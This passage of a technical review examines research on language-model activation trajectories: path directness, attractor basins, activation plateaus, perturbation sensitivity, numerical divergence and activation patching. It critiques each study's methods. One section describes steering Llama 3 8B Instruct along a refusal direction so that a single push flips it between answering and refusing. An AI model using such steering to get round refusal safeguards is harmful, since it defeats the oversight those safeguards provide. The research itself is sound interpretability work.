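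| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the activations of reasoning models follow more direct paths on harder problems than the length of the text would predict, and those of ordinary models don't. In maths, little of this effect remains after correcting for length. In the logic puzzles, the effect is equally strong in both kinds of model, so reasoning training can't be the cause.

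The programming result appeared at all five layers and within the first tenth of the text. It was much weaker in failed attempts (+0.10) than in successful ones (+0.40). Some of the difference between the two kinds of model could also come from where the team cut the texts. Reasoning models mark where their thinking ends, but for ordinary models the team had to guess, for instance by cutting at the first block of code.

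The method of correcting for length also matters. A random walk's directness falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a straight line in log N fits it poorly. At 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the directness is 0.100, 0.032 and 0.010, but the best-fitting line gives 0.092, 0.047 and 0.002. Correcting with this line makes the longest walk look more direct than expected, even though it differs from the others only in length.

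Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1/√N in place of log N, which would remove this error for a random walk, and the results hardly changed. But activations may stay within a limited range, in which case the ends of the path stop moving apart and directness falls faster than 1/√N. Fitting log D against log N allows for any power of N. With that correction, the ranking of models by effect size had almost no relation to the ranking in the main results (rank correlation −0.003). Comparing only problems of similar length partly reversed the ranking (−0.62). The team reports that reasoning models still differed from ordinary ones in programming under all four methods, so that difference is better supported than any single model's result.

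The same problem affects other measures. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) count the principal components needed to capture a given share of a trajectory's variance. In three Qwen2.5 models, this number distinguished easy from hard maths problems with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96. But a longer text has more points, which can spread over more directions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity in reasoning models on programming problems, and its correlation with difficulty dropped from 0.65 to 0.18 once they corrected for length. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) associates correct reasoning with large displacement and low curvature, a result worth checking on texts of equal length.

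Masoomi and colleagues also predicted correctness from the first fifth of each text, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.88. This seems to conflict with the weak early signal in Sun and colleagues' work, but the 86 problems Masoomi and colleagues used ranged from easy to hard, so a classifier could do well by recognising hard problems, without learning anything about a particular attempt. Predicting this way also requires the finished text, because the first fifth depends on the total length. One feature divides the distance between the first and last recorded points by the number of steps, and the classifier also receives both points, so it can in principle work out the length of the whole text.

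### When the evidence changes

Sarfati and colleagues used lists of random numbers in *The Shape of Beliefs*. The right prediction is known at every point in these lists, whereas we can't tell from a maths problem what the model should believe halfway through a solution. Their main model, Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters, represents each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. They recorded the activation at the comma before each number, where the model predicts that number.

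The first thousand numbers came from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then jumped to 700. The model's predicted mean followed quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 steps to return to 100. Over the same period, the activations moved from one region to another.

The team compared this with an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one unchanging bell curve. If n₁ numbers came before the jump and n₂ after it, with n₁ + n₂ = t, that observer predicts

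mean ≈ (300n₁ + 700n₂)/t

standard deviation ≈ √(100² + 400²n₁n₂/t²).

After 300 new numbers, this gives a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. By then the language model had moved almost completely to the new curve, so it must give recent numbers much more weight than older ones.

This is better evidence of attraction than a cluster, because activations that start in the old region move to the new one. But the new numbers alone may keep them there, so the experiment doesn't show two basins that could hold different answers to the same prompt. A more direct test would let the model continue from its own predictions after the jump, to see whether they stay near 700 without outside numbers.

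When the team switched back and forth between the two means, later transitions were faster and straighter. So activations in roughly the same region can leave it at different speeds, depending on how many earlier switches the key-value cache records.

### Clusters mistaken for attractors

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, describe writing as movement downhill on a landscape of meaning, with attractor basins for coherent kinds of text. This is a much stronger claim, and their evidence is weaker. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the landscape, so they look for its effects in last-layer activations from 100-token continuations by six models.

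Their test for basins uses k-means, a procedure that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to the average of its group. They then compute the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its group and b the average distance to the nearest other group, and the score is the mean of

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.517. For 400 continuations of one prompt, three clusters scored 0.64, and they interpreted the clusters as separate basins.

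K-means divides data into however many groups the user specifies, even if the data have no clusters. For example, points spread evenly along a straight line have no clusters, but splitting the line in the middle gives a silhouette score of 0.63. A trajectory that moves steadily from one place to another could therefore score as high as the ones in the paper.

Real clusters wouldn't establish attraction either. Suppose the rule is x → 1.1x, which moves all states away from 0 and from each other. Some states start between 0.9 and 1.1, and others between −1.1 and −0.9. After ten steps, the first group lies between 2.33 and 2.85, and the second between −2.85 and −2.33. The silhouette score is about 0.97 both before and after. The clusters exist only because the states started in two groups. In text, clusters could also arise because similar tokens have similar activations.

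Zhang and colleagues say that their silhouette scores are significantly higher than those of the same activations in shuffled order. This is puzzling because neither k-means nor the silhouette score depends on order, so shuffling should cause only small differences, due to the random start of k-means.

They also tested whether the clusters predict a text's fluency, measured by its perplexity under another model (how poorly that model predicts the text). The silhouette score, the decoding settings and two other measures of the trajectory together explained 54.8 per cent of the variation, compared with 54.7 per cent without the silhouette score.

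The best predictor was the average distance between successive activations. When the team shuffled the activations in time as a check, its coefficient was −0.55, compared with −0.96 without shuffling, so a large part of its predictive power doesn't depend on the order of the activations. Both coefficients are negative, whereas the one in the main results is positive.

Zhang and colleagues never pushed an activation out of its cluster to see whether it would go back.

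### Whether the shape affects the answer

A reliable correlation between a curve and an answer doesn't show that one causes the other. A mistake in arithmetic could produce both the unusual curve and the wrong answer, in which case straightening the curve wouldn't correct the mistake. Testing whether the curve affects the answer requires changing the activations and letting the model continue.

In one of several experiments, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average activation before a step from the average activation before the final answer, which gave a direction towards the end of the reasoning. Adding this vector made solutions shorter, and subtracting it made them longer. At strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. At about 0.8 and above, the model began to repeat steps without making progress. The direction therefore influences when the model stops,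 but the experiment doesn't show that the region at the end attracts activations.

They also used the correctness classifier to decide when to intervene. Adding the word "Step" to make the model continue lowered accuracy by 1.59 points when applied to every problem. Accuracy rose by 0.91 points when they intervened only on the 12 per cent of solutions that the classifier flagged as likely wrong. The intervention corrected only 26 of the 90 wrong solutions in this group and spoiled 14 correct ones, a net gain of 12 questions out of 1,319.

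Their most direct test of the trajectory's shape used an "ideal" path, the average activation of correct solutions at each step. When a new solution strayed too far from this path, they moved its activation back towards the path. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 per cent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 per cent on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The seven-step figures match 44 and 49 correct answers out of 65, so that gain may be only five more correct answers. Moving activations by the same amount in random directions would help show whether the ideal path itself matters.

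To look for a cause of their programming result, Gjølbye and colleagues found the direction in activation space that best predicted a problem's difficulty and pushed a reasoning model along it while it wrote. The corrected link between difficulty and directness changed no more systematically than under random pushes of the same size, and the length of the text stayed within 5 per cent. They also removed the three difficulty-predicting directions from the recorded activations, and the link barely changed. This is weak evidence, because removing three directions out of 3,584 would hardly change any distance. The steering result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that this direction doesn't control the shape of the path.

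A trajectory that leads to a wrong answer can still contain activations that help the model reach the right one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that some activations from failed chains of thought produced the correct answer when inserted into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. Someone with only the recording would label the whole chain a failure. Activation patching, covered in a later section, is needed to show that the correct answer was still reachable from some points in the chain.

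## Perturbation experiments: what becomes of small changes to activations

If an activation lies in a basin, a small change to it should have little effect on what the later layers compute, but a change that moves it across the boundary should have a large effect. Researchers test this by changing an activation, running the rest of the model, and comparing the result with an unchanged run. The results seem contradictory. In some experiments, later layers damp quite large changes, but in others, a change as small as a rounding error can lead to completely different text.

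### Plateaus between two activations

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the small open model Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet". The other ended in "in" instead of "very", and the model continues it with "a". Let A and B be the activations of the two last tokens after the first layer. The team replaced A with

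A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They ran the remaining layers each time and measured how far the last layer's activation had moved from its original value.

For this pair, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions and conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different ones. Softmax saturation can't explain the flat stretches, because they measured activations rather than probabilities.

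Stable regions develop during training. The team repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. Models with random weights gave an almost straight line, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to seven billion parameters. Most other model families they tried behaved similarly, but Gemma did not, although later experiments that rotated activations found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B.

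Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They found that the plateaus form gradually, with each layer making them slightly flatter and the boundary sharper. They then held either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs at their average over the whole interpolation. The plateaus remained when the attention outputs were held constant but disappeared when the feed-forward outputs were held constant. The feed-forward networks were also most sensitive at the boundary, as measured by the size of their Jacobians.

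A small effect in each layer can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose that each layer takes a point a fraction s of the way from A to B and moves it to the fraction 3s² − 2s³:

| Start | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.263 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.737 |
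| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.960 | 0.995 |

The points at 0.10 and 0.30 almost merge with A, while those at 0.45 and 0.55 move far apart.

But these are relative distances. Suppose that the distance between A and B also triples in every layer, growing from 1 to 81. The point that started 0.30 away from A then ends 0.37 away from it. On a plot of relative distance, the point appears to move toward A, although it has moved slightly further away. Shinkle and Heimersheim's main plots show the distance to A divided by the sum of the distances to A and B, and Janiak and colleagues divide by the total change in the output. Neither measure can show whether activations on a plateau get closer together.

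### Which changes get through

Damping also depends on the direction of the perturbation. Many researchers believe that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, called features, and that a model has more features than dimensions. If so, the features must overlap slightly, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A model that computes with overlapping features should suppress this noise but still respond to real changes in a feature.

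Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the second-to-last-layer activation further than a set threshold.

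To get candidate features, they averaged the differences between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two candidate features. If φ is the mixing angle, with 0° for one pure direction and 90° for the other, the plateau-breaking angles α(φ) closely fit the curve

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1,

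where α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions.

The exponent p shows whether the model responds differently to pure directions than to mixtures of them. If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each pure direction. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger perturbation. When the model is equally sensitive to the two directions, the sine of the plateau-breaking angle for an equal mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times that for a pure direction. This factor is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it can't exceed 1.41.

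In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for the matched-prompt directions and just under 2.2 for directions found by two automatic feature-finding methods. Random directions and other controls gave medians between 1.97 and 2.02. Gradually rotating the matched-prompt directions towards random ones lowered the exponent to 2. Five other models also gave exponents above 2 for matched-prompt directions.

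The difference is consistent but small, since a mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent larger. The true effect may be stronger, because the candidates only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that roughly matched them. But a high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, since in preliminary experiments, searching for the highest exponents found directions that didn't behave like features.

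Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may be unrelated to error correction. For example, real activations might lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and the layers might move slightly displaced activations back towards it. Whatever the cause, random noise is a poor test of whether an answer is stable, because the model may be more sensitive to changes along meaningful directions.

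### Probing activation space with a circle

The most detailed evidence for basins comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a separate project from Finlayson's work on token rankings. They worked with models of seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Instead of joining two activations with a straight line, they drew a circle through an activation x, centred on the origin:

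γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here x̂ is the direction of x, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to x. At θ = 0 the point is x, and at 90° it is a vector of the same length in the direction u. Keeping the length constant makes sense because the layers of these models respond mainly to an activation's direction.

The team passed every point on the circle through a block f of one or more layers, which gave a new closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They computed its speed, ‖dη/dθ‖, or how fast the output moves as the angle changes. Where the speed is low, neighbouring points on the circle end up closer together than elsewhere. The team calls a trough in the speed an attracting basin.

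This meaning of "attracting" is weaker than the strict one. On the original circle, the speed equals the radius everywhere. Suppose the radius is 10 and the output speed is 30 near the activation but 90 elsewhere. Neighbouring points near the activation end up three times as far apart as they started, compared with nine times elsewhere. The block would bring them closer together only if the output speed there were below 10. Finlayson and colleagues say they are mainly interested in relative expansion, so their troughs don't by themselves show that the layers pull activations together. Each circle also tests only one direction of change, while a basin in the strict sense must be stable in every direction.

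Finlayson and colleagues compared activations from real text with three kinds of synthetic ones. The first kind had random directions but realistic lengths. The second came from shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations. The third, and most realistic, came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

One difference was in growth, or how much a layer lengthened an activation. Real activations typically sat on a small peak of growth inside a wider region where growth was low. Gaussian and shuffled activations lay in the same kind of region but mostly without the peak, and many layers shortened them. At each model's best layer, growth alone distinguished real activations from Gaussian ones with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. It was much less effective in some other layers, and at layer 36 of Qwen the AUC was 0.478, no better than guessing.

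As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real ones. The team interprets this as error correction that moves the synthetic activations into natural regions of activation space. But two activations can grow at the same rate and still be far apart. Measuring the distance from the synthetic activations to the nearest real ones at each layer would test the interpretation more directly.

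The team could distinguish real from synthetic activations by drawing a circle through two activations and passing it through several layers, but not by the speed near a single activation. Between two real activations there was usually a peak in speed, which they call a barrier, while two synthetic activations generally shared a single trough. The height of the barrier distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that synthetic activations assembled from learned features didn't have plateaus around them as real ones did.

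The barriers show that the layers stretch the space between real activations more than the space around each one. They don't yet establish that barriers exist between rival answers to the same question, because the team drew its pairs at random, and most came from unrelated texts whose continuations a model has to distinguish anyway. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts.

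Some experiments also removed the context, leaving only the marker at the start of the text, to isolate the effect of the feed-forward networks. The profiles of length growth looked similar with the full context. Still, an experiment without context can't show what would happen in a longer text, where attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

### Steering between basins

To connect the troughs to behaviour, Finlayson and colleagues looked along directions that change what a model writes. They computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct by subtracting its average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. They then mapped the space around each token of an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and of a refusal to explain how to poison someone.

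Many of the maps had two troughs along the refusal direction, one containing activations from the helpful answer and the other containing those from the refusal. When the team moved only the first activation of the sky response into the refusal trough, the model refused, and its later activations also tended to lie in that trough.

The experiment shows that one push at one token can change a whole response, but not that the trough keeps the later activations in place. By the later tokens, the refusal is already in the text and the key-value cache, which may be enough to make the model continue it. Comparing this push with a slightly smaller one that stops short of the barrier would help.

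The team tested more systematically how much the barriers matter by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia articles from the average for Chinese ones and added the difference to activations from English text. Maps along such directions showed separate troughs for English, Chinese and Greek, of which the English one was by far the largest. In a version without context, they recorded which token the model would write at each point. Points in the English and Chinese troughs produced tokens in the corresponding language.

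This suggested pushing each activation to the lowest point of the next trough, since a fixed push might move some activations too far and others not far enough. The team compared this basin-aware method with an untuned push and with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They also tested an oracle, which chose the best strength for each token by looking at the results. The table gives the percentages of next tokens under greedy decoding that were Chinese or clearly not Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The rest were neutral, such as punctuation.

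| Method | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed strength | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Basin-aware strength | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Oracle | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

On web text from outside the tuning set, the basin-aware method closed 41 per cent of the gap in Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the oracle, but on Wikipedia it closed only 9 per cent. The location of the trough therefore helps somewhat in deciding where to stop, and using it takes almost no tuning. It isn't clear how much of the gain depends on basins, since other ways of adapting the strength to each activation might also beat a fixed push. The test also covers only the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model would continue in Chinese without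 further steering.

### Differences that stay hidden until a word changes

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca and colleagues studied much smaller changes and followed them as the model generated text. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They also computed the Jacobian of each component to see which components make small differences grow.

The spectral norm of a Jacobian is the largest factor by which it stretches any small change. For both attention and the feed-forward networks, this norm was above 1 in every layer. Normalisation works against this expansion. Its Jacobian, for an activation x with D dimensions, is

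(√D/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

The second bracket removes the part of a change that points along x, and the factor in front shrinks the rest if x is long. The residual connection carries the original change forward in full. Suppose normalisation divides a change by 10 and the feed-forward network triples the result. The layer then adds a change 0.3 times as large as the original, so the total is between 0.7 and 1.3 times its previous size. A component can therefore strongly amplify a change in its input without affecting the residual stream much.

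The team also followed small finite changes through whole layers. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to r^0.993, where r is the initial size, so doubling the initial change almost exactly doubled the later one. This exponent describes how the later size depends on the initial size, not how fast changes grow across layers, so it isn't a Lyapunov exponent or evidence of chaos. A second model, Phi-4-mini, behaved similarly.

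Jaca and colleagues slightly perturbed the starting vectors of a prompt and had the model generate text with greedy decoding. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the perturbed and unperturbed runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations could shrink. When the tokens later differed, the distance jumped. The number of tokens before the runs first differ is the first-divergence time.

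A change to the activations at one token can affect other tokens before it fades. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a concept vector to the activations of one sentence in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the changed and unchanged activations rose back towards 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector shrank. But in the layer just after the change, all 32 attention heads at the last token increased their attention to the changed sentence more than to any other. When the team asked the model which of ten sentences they had changed, it was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

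Some of the recovery in cosine similarity may occur only because activations grow longer with depth. If a difference of length 6 is at right angles to an activation of length 10, the cosine similarity between the changed and unchanged vectors is 0.86. If the activation grows to length 100 while the difference stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.998, even though no layer has removed any of the difference.

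Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. The runs never diverged when each token could attend only to itself. They diverged almost immediately with very short windows, never with intermediate ones, and consistently but later with long ones.

The stability at intermediate lengths follows from the architecture. With 28 layers and a window of w tokens, an activation can depend on tokens at most 28(w − 1) places back. Once both runs have produced that many identical tokens after the prompt, the perturbation can no longer affect the output, so the runs will stay identical. In an ordinary model, later tokens can still attend to the perturbed prompt, so it can change a word much later.

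Jaca and colleagues describe the behaviour as chaotic, but the jump is weak evidence for chaos in the strict sense. After the first different token, the model is continuing two different texts, so the distance between them no longer measures how a small difference grows. They note that exponential curves generally fit the separation poorly and that the Lyapunov exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete.

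### When a small difference changes a word

Whether a small perturbation changes the next token depends largely on how close the top two tokens' scores are. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the winner changes if and only if the perturbation raises some other token's score, relative to the winner's, by more than the winner's original lead over that token. If token a leads token b by 5.00 to 4.98, raising b's score by 0.03 makes b the winner. The same change would have no effect if a led by 2.

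The perturbations in these experiments came from rounding. Six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters ran on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. Depending on the model, 49 to 100 per cent of prompts led to different texts in the two formats. For models outside the Qwen family, the texts first diverged after a median of 34 to 50 tokens.

With TinyLlama, the model Du and colleagues studied most closely, 59 of 100 maths prompts diverged. The activation errors were about as large in the prompts that diverged as in those that didn't, but the top token's lead differed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point of divergence. In the other 29, the lead was at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute these divergences to errors that had accumulated earlier.

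Smaller errors make divergence much rarer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems under different computing configurations. Over 90 per cent of the examples diverged with BF16, but only 2.2 per cent did with the 32-bit format FP32.

If differences grew exponentially, a smaller initial error would only delay the divergence. FP32 rounds about 65,500 times more finely than BF16, so at a growth rate of λ per token the delay would be ln(65,500)/λ, or about 11/λ tokens. For λ = 0.01 that is about 1,100 tokens, and many reasoning texts are longer. The fall from over 90 to 2.2 per cent therefore suggests that differences usually grow slowly or not at all before the first flip, which agrees with the quiet period that Jaca and colleagues observed. If so, the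 chance of a flip at each token depends on how often the top two scores differ by less than the error.

Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different answer. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a set of programming problems, the two number formats produced identical text for only 26.2 per cent of the problems, but the same pass-or-fail result on the tests for 97.6 per cent. On maths problems, most of which the model got wrong, the number format changed whether the answer was correct in 19 per cent of cases. First-divergence time therefore measures how stable the text is, and can't by itself show whether the model has crossed into the basin of another answer.

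### Whether damping and sensitivity conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the measurements are compared on the same terms. The plateau experiments measure whether a change grows less in one place than in another, while Jaca and colleagues measure whether it grows at all. A change near a real activation can double in size while a similar change near a boundary grows twentyfold. The plateau experiments would then classify the change near the real activation as damped, and Jaca and colleagues would classify it as growing.

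The proportional response that Jaca and colleagues found is also compatible with plateaus. Tiny changes around one activation grow by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the change. In the plateau experiments, which use much larger changes, often all the way from one activation to another, this factor varies along the route. Similarly, a smooth curve is almost straight over any short enough stretch, even if it bends sharply somewhere along its length.

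A change can also be too small for its effect to be measured properly. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed an input by an amount ε and divided the resulting change in the last layer's activation by ε. At ε = 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio broadly followed the Jacobian and was larger along directions that the Jacobian stretches more. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the ratios were very large and similar across very different directions. Even smaller changes usually disappeared in rounding and had no effect.

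In the middle range, which Islam and colleagues call chaotic, the large ratios of output change to input change come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. If rounding shifts the output by 0.0001 regardless of the size of the input change, the ratio is 0.001 for an input change of 0.1 and a million for one of 10⁻¹⁰. The team showed that rounding was the cause by averaging many runs with added noise. Along the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a ratio above 900, but the average of 100 measurements was near 600, close to the Jacobian's value of 615.

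Rounding may also have contributed to some of the divergences in *Chaos in reason*. Jaca and colleagues put the rounding floor at about 0.0005 in the activations, which is close to the size of their perturbations to the starting vectors, 0.00035 or 0.0004. The floor and the perturbation sizes aren't directly comparable, though, because the perturbations grow in the early layers.

The plateau experiments also generally cover one forward pass, while first-divergence time covers many. In a single pass, the feed-forward networks can damp a change at the token where it occurs. Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that attention hardly matters for plateaus applies to this case, because all the earlier tokens in their two prompts were the same. Over many tokens, the model can keep attending to earlier differences, and each new token may bring another near-tie. A model can therefore damp a perturbation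 in nearly every pass and still write a different text.

Choosing a single token at each step is what keeps small differences hidden. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed this step. Instead of a chosen token's embedding, the vector that stands for it at the input, Jones fed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stayed fixed and each new vector x replaced the last, so the same rule applied at every step and x was the whole state. One step multiplies a small difference by

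(1/T) Σ J,

where T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the network, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's predicted probabilities. When one token is almost certain, Σ is close to zero and small differences die out. When several tokens compete, differences can grow.

The loop in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature and steering strength. The chaotic loops had positive Lyapunov exponents over the measured runs. In another test, Jones changed only how the computer grouped the runs into batches, which alters the rounding. This changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. These results don't carry over directly to ordinary generation, which feeds back one definite token at a time and keeps a growing context.

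## Replacing activations to turn one answer into another

Researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find which activations cause the difference between two answers. If false answers lie in a deep basin, patching should change a correct answer to a false one more easily than the reverse. One study claims to have found this asymmetry, but its data suggest a simpler explanation.

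### How patching works

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with three forward passes. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. The model then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third pass, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower pass. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where that information is.

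Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that breaking a correct answer and restoring it are different tests. Suppose a model answers correctly only if two components both carry the right information. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but repairing one in a corrupted run doesn't restore it, because the other is still wrong. If either component is enough on its own, repairing one restores the answer, but corrupting one doesn't break it. An asymmetry between breaking and restoring can therefore come from how components combine, without any basins.

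A patch changes the answer only if its effect on the scores is large enough to overcome the original answer's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend measuring the difference in scores, because counting changed answers misses every effect too small to change the answer.

### Two answers to the same prompt

Gokturk Akarlar's *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* applies patching to false answers. Akarlar looked for prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes falsely, because comparing answers to different prompts would mix up the effect of the answer with that of the prompt.

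The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. It completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at temperature 0.7, and a program labelled the completions correct, false or neither by searching them for particular words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false.

One of these prompts was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". Three completions gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, and 17 gave Yangon, the largest city and former capital. A correct completion went on to say "It was built from scratch in", and a false one went on to say "It is the largest city in Myanmar".

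Akarlar compared the average next-token predictions of correct and false runs. The predictions for the first new token were identical because both kinds of run had the same prompt. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the predictions differed clearly as soon as the model had processed that token. The study describes this as immediate commitment to one of two basins, but predictions after "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw" would differ in any language model because the texts differ. Two groups of correct runs with different first words would probably also diverge, and comparing them would show how much of the difference is related to whether the answer is true.

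Akarlar tested patching on eight of the 27 prompts, with three trials per prompt, giving 24 trials for each layer and direction. Each patch replaced the activation of the first generated token at one layer. Putting an activation from a false run into a correct run produced false outputs in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, with the peak at layer 20. The reverse patch produced correct outputs in up to 33.3 per cent, with the peak at layer 24. Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

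### What the comparison leaves out

The study compares both figures with a baseline of 10.4 per cent, the share of correct answers when the model answers the prompt again. That baseline is suitable for correction, but corruption should be compared with how often a new attempt gives a false answer. In the Myanmar example, sampling again after a correct run would give a false answer 85 per cent of the time without any patching.

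The paper's table of results for each prompt allows a rough estimate of this missing baseline. Across all 27 prompts, 297 of 540 completions (55 per cent) were false. The rate was probably higher for the eight patched prompts, which the paper doesn't identify, because only 10.4 per cent of new attempts at them were correct, compared with 32 per cent for all 27. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers in the table averaged 16 per cent correct, and between 74 and 81 per cent of their completions were false, depending on how a tie for eighth place is broken. A corruption rate of 87.5 per cent is only slightly above that.

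The average results over all 28 layers are even more telling:

| Outputs | Correct (%) | False (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs patched with a false activation | 15.0 | 68.5 | 16.5 |
| False runs patched with a correct activation | 16.0 | 67.2 | 16.8 |
| New attempts, all 27 prompts | 32.4 | 55.0 | 12.6 |
| New attempts, eight prompts with the fewest correct answers | 16.3 | 74.4–80.6 | 3.1–9.4 |

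The two kinds of patch produced almost the same mix of outputs. On average, it made no difference whether the original run was correct or false. One would expect this if each trial had sampled a new answer and the patch had little effect.

The results at the last layer support the same conclusion. A patch there can influence only the choice of the next token, because no later layer computes keys and values from it. Yet patching there made 79 per cent of correct runs false, more than at most other layers. This would be surprising if the correct first word had stayed in the text. The paper's description of the method doesn't specify whether it did, but the published code should show this.

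Chance could also explain the peaks. Akarlar tested 28 layers and reported the best one for each direction without correcting for the number of tests, and calls these results exploratory. Suppose that trials are independent and that patching works equally well at every layer, at the average rates of 68.5 per cent for corruption and 16 per cent for correction. The best of 28 layers would then reach 87.5 per cent corruption in about 58 per cent of experiments, and 33.3 per cent correction in about 55 per cent.

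Further tests in the study didn't reproduce the corruption peak. When Akarlar patched layer 20 again to compare different tokens, corruption was between 58 and 67 per cent. The reported correction rate for a single patch at this layer and token ranges from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent across four parts of the paper.

This variation also weakens the claim that leaving the false basin takes sustained intervention. That claim rests on a rise in correction from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of five trials out of 24, when the patch covered four successive tokens instead of one. Elsewhere in the paper, a patch on one token also achieved 33.3 per cent.

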